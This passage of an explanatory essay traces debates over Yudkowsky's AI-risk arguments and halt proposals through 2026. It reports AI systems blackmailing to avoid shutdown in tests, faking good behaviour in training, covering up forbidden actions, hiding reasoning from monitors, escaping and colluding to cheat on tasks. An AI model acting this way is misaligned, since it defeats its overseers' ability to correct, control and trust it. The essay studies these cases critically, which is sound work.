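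He also thought AI development need not involve a great leap from safe training to dangerous use. Developers would keep training their systems as these gradually became more intelligent, and by the time an AI could overwhelm humanity, earlier ones would already have sped up alignment research. How much this helps depends on whether people notice and fix most failures along the way. To use invented numbers, suppose there are twenty generations of AI, each with a 1% chance of a fatal failure that nobody catches. Humanity then has an 82% chance of surviving all twenty. If the risk is 20% per generation, the chance is about 1%. Even with gradual progress, each generation must therefore be very reliable.

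Christiano preferred to compare training with animal breeding rather than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thought that if people bred humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, they would probably get both, at least across the range of behaviour we see in humans today. He thought the process might eventually break down, but at a level far beyond current human abilities. The breeding comparison is better in one respect, since AI companies do select for good behaviour on purpose. But breeders also see only behaviour, so the worry remains that an AI could behave well for the wrong reasons. Christiano conceded a version of this point, writing that beyond some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence.

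He thought MIRI's failure to solve corrigibility was weak evidence, because few people had ever worked on the problem and MIRI would probably also have failed at most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

Christiano's most practical objection was to the pivotal act. An AI company with enough power to restrict the world's computers could also dictate to every government, and governments would see it as a threat to their existence. Aligned AIs could instead reduce the danger gradually, by helping with research and demonstrating the risks. And if the aim was to restrict computers, he thought ordinary politics was much more likely to achieve it than Yudkowsky thought humanity was to survive. This is hard to answer on Yudkowsky's own estimate, because someone who puts survival near 0% should be interested in a political campaign with even a 1% chance of success.

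### How much weight his record deserves

Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* largely because of the April essay. He worried that people were adopting its conclusion out of respect for Yudkowsky, whose earlier forecasts about nanotechnology and AI, he thought, showed a habit of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence. He did not try to refute Yudkowsky's arguments, but he recommended giving Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

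Garfinkel admitted that he had picked out failures, and later accepted that he had not done enough to defend his recommendation. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky at length, thought the method itself was wrong. He argued that Yudkowsky had seen the importance of AI risk long before most people, and that many researchers had since moved towards his views. Ngo also argued that anyone breaking new ground will have a mixed track record, and that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim.

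Garfinkel replied that someone can be unusually original without giving reliable probabilities. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained why the probabilities matter. Preventing a deadly pandemic loses nearly all its long-term value if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, but keeps more than half if the chance is below 50%. Ngo answered that people should not take a single number from Yudkowsky and ignore the rest of his thinking, such as his low opinion of most ways to spend money on AI safety.

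They were partly answering different questions. Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky closely and take the general direction of his views seriously. It does not support a near-zero chance of survival, and Ngo did not claim that it did, since he also thought Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident. The record also cannot show whether any step of the June argument is false.

### Evidence from 2026

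By 2026 researchers could test one step of the argument directly, on AIs far more capable than those of 2022. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional situations in which Anthropic's model Claude, working on its own, could do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They wanted to know which kinds of training would prevent this and also improve Claude's behaviour in other situations.

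The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations very similar to the test. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so the researchers might only have made the problem harder to see, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared.

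They then tried examples in which a human user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, with no power to act and nothing of its own at stake. These examples worked as well on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and they gave the best overall result in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on stories about AIs behaving well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In their experiments, improvements of this kind survived later rounds of training.

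So good behaviour can carry over to different situations, and some methods make it carry over much better than others. That counts against any version of Yudkowsky's argument in which training teaches only narrow habits, but it does not show that Claude has the goals its makers intended. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that the same training is compatible with more than one set of values. But the developers chose the documents, so they had more influence over the outcome than the comparison with evolution suggests.

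Christiano's hope that AIs would help with alignment also has some support. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AIs look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception. The AIs' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the AIs could measure their progress against existing tests, and there are no tests for the faults that worried Yudkowsky most, which are those nobody has yet seen.

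*Teaching Claude Why* reports real successes, but such successes are far from routine. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained why Anthropic's researchers who study the inner workings of AI were turning to immediate safety problems. AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models could also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch bad intentions by reading what they write. Lindsey added that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

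None of these studies could test the step that matters most to Yudkowsky, because none of the models had a realistic chance of taking over the world. An AI that behaves well out of goodwill may act exactly like one that is waiting for such a chance, until the chance comes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

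The behaviour of present models is still some evidence about the path to the first critical try. Christiano's forecast of gradual progress becomes more believable if good behaviour keeps carrying over as each generation becomes more capable, and Yudkowsky's forecast does if it keeps failing in new situations. Neither result would settle what happens on the critical try itself. That is a strong reason for caution, but it also makes a survival chance near 0% hard to justify, because Yudkowsky had no observations of that step either, only a chain of plausible arguments and the single case of human evolution.

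## 2023 to 2026: the call for a worldwide halt

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop voluntarily. None of the leading companies stopped.

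Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that he respected those who had and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. AI research had taken more than sixty years to get this far, and he thought that making a superintelligence safe could easily take half as long, or about thirty years, which is sixty times the length of the proposed pause.

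### The terms of the halt

Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would shut down the big computer clusters, track every GPU sold, and set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. They would lower this ceiling as algorithms made training more efficient. He would have liked to exempt AIs trained only for biology, but was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated matters. If a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

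In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that holding back would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely. The new proposal tries to meet that exception, so it may not be a reversal of his view. Tracking GPUs deals with hardware, and the falling ceiling on computing power for training is meant to deal with software.

However, a falling ceiling cannot do this for long. If, again, better algorithms halve the computing power needed each year, a ceiling that starts at 10^25 operations, about half of outside estimates for GPT-4, has to fall to about 10^22 in ten years. A single good AI chip from 2023 could perform that many operations in less than a year. Governments would then have to police individual chips or stop the research that produces better algorithms. Yudkowsky did not mention restricting research in the article, though he did later.

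His forecast had not changed either. Two days after the article appeared, he wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy, and added, "I expect that we all die". But his opinion of the public had changed. Friends had told him that people outside the AI industry, on first hearing about the risk of extinction, tended to say that maybe we should not build it. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he thought it saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. In 2008 he had thought it much easier to fund a technical project than to change world politics. By 2023 he had no technical project he believed in, so even a very small chance of political success looked good by comparison.

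### Airstrikes and nuclear war

Some readers accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, or for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He answered that he supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant that an alliance should bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. But he had also written that diplomats should put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. His plan therefore accepts some risk of nuclear war, as its critics say.

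He defended this by pointing out that all law rests on force. People who break the law go to jail, and a treaty that works may require sanctions or a war. He thought honest advocates should acknowledge this openly so that opponents could argue it was too much to accept. He also distinguished lawful force by states from unlawful violence by individuals, which he did not endorse. He thought an alliance prepared to strike should say so well in advance, because countries have ended up in world wars by misjudging what others would fight over.

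This is a good answer to the charge of violence, but he was asking for more than most treaties do, because treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, as he admitted. His precedent for striking an outsider was Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme, with far more resources than before. A country that did not believe in the danger from AI might likewise hide its data centres instead of giving them up.

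Whether the risk is worth taking depends heavily on how likely extinction is without a halt. To use invented numbers, suppose a halt would remove a fifth of the extinction risk. Someone who puts that risk at 95% would expect a halt to lower it by 19 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 10% would expect a drop of only 2 points.

Suppose that enforcing the halt adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a major nuclear war. The first person will accept this readily, especially since some people would probably survive such a war. The second has to weigh 2 points of extinction risk against 5 points of risk of a war that might kill billions, and also loses whatever good AI would have done in the meantime. The second person might still choose the halt if they care enough about future generations, but the decision is much closer. The two could agree about everything involving treaties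 and airstrikes and still disagree about the policy.

Another objection is that a halt would require intrusive surveillance inside the countries that sign. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported an exchange between Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who wanted a pause in training the most advanced AIs, and the technology founder Max Hodak, who said that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". How much surveillance a ban would take depends on how much hardware a dangerous AI needs. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips by its electricity use, but not ten chips in someone's home. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, so a halt becomes more intrusive the later it starts.

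### MIRI turns to politics

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research from then on. It had already given up on its main research programme, and now had even less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. The public response had also been better than it expected. The article had been TIME's most visited page for a week, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

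MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It wanted governments that were not ready for one to at least build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. This is much easier to ask for, because someone who puts the risk at 10% and would never agree to a halt today could still want the ability to impose one later.

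MIRI thought these efforts would very probably fail, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. One staff member disagreed, and thought that research was what MIRI did best and that strong technical evidence would persuade government scientists and company managers better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The biggest product of the new strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They meant the title literally, arguing that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence using methods like today's, every human will die.

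Most of the reasoning is the same as in 2022, rewritten for people who know nothing about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares explained that engineers grow a modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the AI performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it intends. They also added a new example, sucralose, to the comparison with evolution. Humans evolved to like sweet food because sugar supplies energy, and then invented a sweetener that supplies none.

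Yudkowsky and Soares then compared the problem with three kinds of engineering that regularly go wrong. Nobody can repair a space probe by hand after launch. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. In computer security, an intelligent opponent searches for the one flaw the designers missed. They argued that a superintelligence combines all these difficulties, and that its builders understand it far less well than nuclear engineers understand a reactor.

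They proposed the halt Yudkowsky had called for in 2023, but in more detail. Since nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous, they suggested a very low limit. It would be illegal to have more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They also wanted to ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods, which the TIME proposal had not covered.

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI turned these ideas into a draft international agreement, to be led by the United States and China. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4, and allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Owners must register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, leading chips from 2022. The book's limit is eight of the best chips of 2024, which were up to about twice as fast, so the two limits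 are similar.

The cluster limit and the training limit support each other. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at peak. If training uses 40% of that, an unregistered cluster of 16 would have to run for about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Someone could still cheat by secretly linking many small clusters or by finding a much better algorithm, which is why the draft also calls for tracking chips and restricting research. People could keep using existing AI models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of GPT-4.

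The limits also apply to governments, even when they act together. Some people who fear a race between companies would prefer one closely controlled international project. MIRI (2025) argued that even if all other development were banned, by far the most likely outcome of such a project is that everyone dies. A single project would remove the pressure to hurry, but its scientists would still not know how to align what they were building.

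### Smarter people as the way out

Yudkowsky does not want the halt to last forever, and MIRI has said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. But he and Soares think people are not yet intelligent enough to solve alignment. They want to use the halt to make some people much smarter, for example by uploading their minds into computers, and then leave alignment to those people.

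In 1999 Yudkowsky expected uploading to arrive twenty years after AI, and concluded that AI had to come first. With a halt, uploading would come first. An enhanced human also starts out with human motives, which nobody knows how to give to an AI. And governments could tell more easily whether an enhancement method had worked than whether a new AI was safe.

Some readers of MIRI's plans replied that human motives might not be enough. An uploaded person thinking a million times faster than everyone else could destroy the world by accident, or come to want something the rest of us would hate. Enhancing many people gradually, so that none gets far ahead, would reduce this danger.

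A harder problem is how long the halt would have to last. Children chosen as embryos for high intelligence would need more than twenty years to grow up and learn the subject, and nobody knows how to upload a human mind. To use invented rates, a halt with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have only a 40% chance of lasting thirty years. At 1% a year, the chance would be 74%. A halt meant to last until people are smarter therefore has to be far more durable than one meant to last only a few years.

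### What reviewers made of the book

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander was broadly sympathetic. He thought the proposed treaty, including the threat of military strikes, was about what you would expect from people who believed AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He disliked the middle of the book, a story in which a company leaves a new AI called Sable running on mathematics problems and it plots its escape. Sable's abilities leap suddenly because of a fictional technique, which Alexander thought made the danger sound like science fiction. He preferred stories in which AI improves more gradually, such as *AI 2027*, which he had helped write. Yudkowsky and Soares had presented Sable only as one example of how things could go.

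Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, thought the problem was in the book's argument, not just its story. She argued that Yudkowsky's earlier work had relied on an intelligence explosion to support the claim that there will be only one chance, and that the book keeps this claim but hardly defends the idea of an explosion. Without an explosion, researchers could learn from slightly weaker AIs first, as Christiano had argued in 2022.

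Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because gradual progress also leads to a first critical try. He was right, but the speed of progress still affects how much people know when they make that try, and therefore how confident anyone should be that they will fail.

The least sympathetic review came from three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work and so has a financial interest in the question. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accepted that the book was the nearest thing to a standard case for AI doom, but complained that it offers parables and analogies instead of evidence, and that its theory makes few predictions anyone could check before it is too late. Yudkowsky's case does have this weakness, but a danger that is hard to test in advance may still be real.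 People who are unsure about it can still want a halt if they think the risk is high enough to justify one, even if they don't share the near-certainty in the book's title. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also treated the matter as open.

### The politics of 2026

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, celebrating "still being alive and fighting" and giving away a thousand copies. The tone was very different from that of "Death With Dignity". The book had been an instant bestseller and had drawn praise from people as different as the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon, and a congressman had held it up in the chamber.

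They also wrote that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. They said groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources, and that OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July. These events support Yudkowsky's low opinion of the industry's caution. But they were failures that people survived and could study, which Christiano had expected to see before any fatal one.

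A week later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that came closer to Yudkowsky's position than most people would have expected in 2023. ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) that it would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a new federal department. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary, proposes up to twenty years in prison for people who break the rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill has not become law.

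The proposal differs from Yudkowsky's demand in two ways. First, the pause on advanced AI would end once the new agency had rules and a process for reviewing models, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. Second, it would ban AI systems based on what they can do, while Yudkowsky wanted to limit the computing power used to train them. He had warned in TIME that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found, but if Yudkowsky is right, that would be too late.

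Sanders and Casar also defined superintelligence to include AIs that only match humans across a broad range of tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Abroad, the bill relies on diplomacy and export controls, and its summary includes nothing like the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed.

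On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and that it was moving more than a hundred additional staff from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

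This was a voluntary delay by one company, which continued its other research. Lifland (2026), who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He expected more from the 14-day wait, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. He thought that making the risk very small would take many years. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he wanted a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. If China refused, he would have America resume and go as slowly as it could without losing. Yudkowsky's plan has no such fallback, because he thinks the AI would kill everyone no matter who built it.

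Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason he gave was that authoritarian states must not build it first, which is close to Yudkowsky's 1999 argument against banning nanotechnology. He also cited the great benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it stopped believing that.
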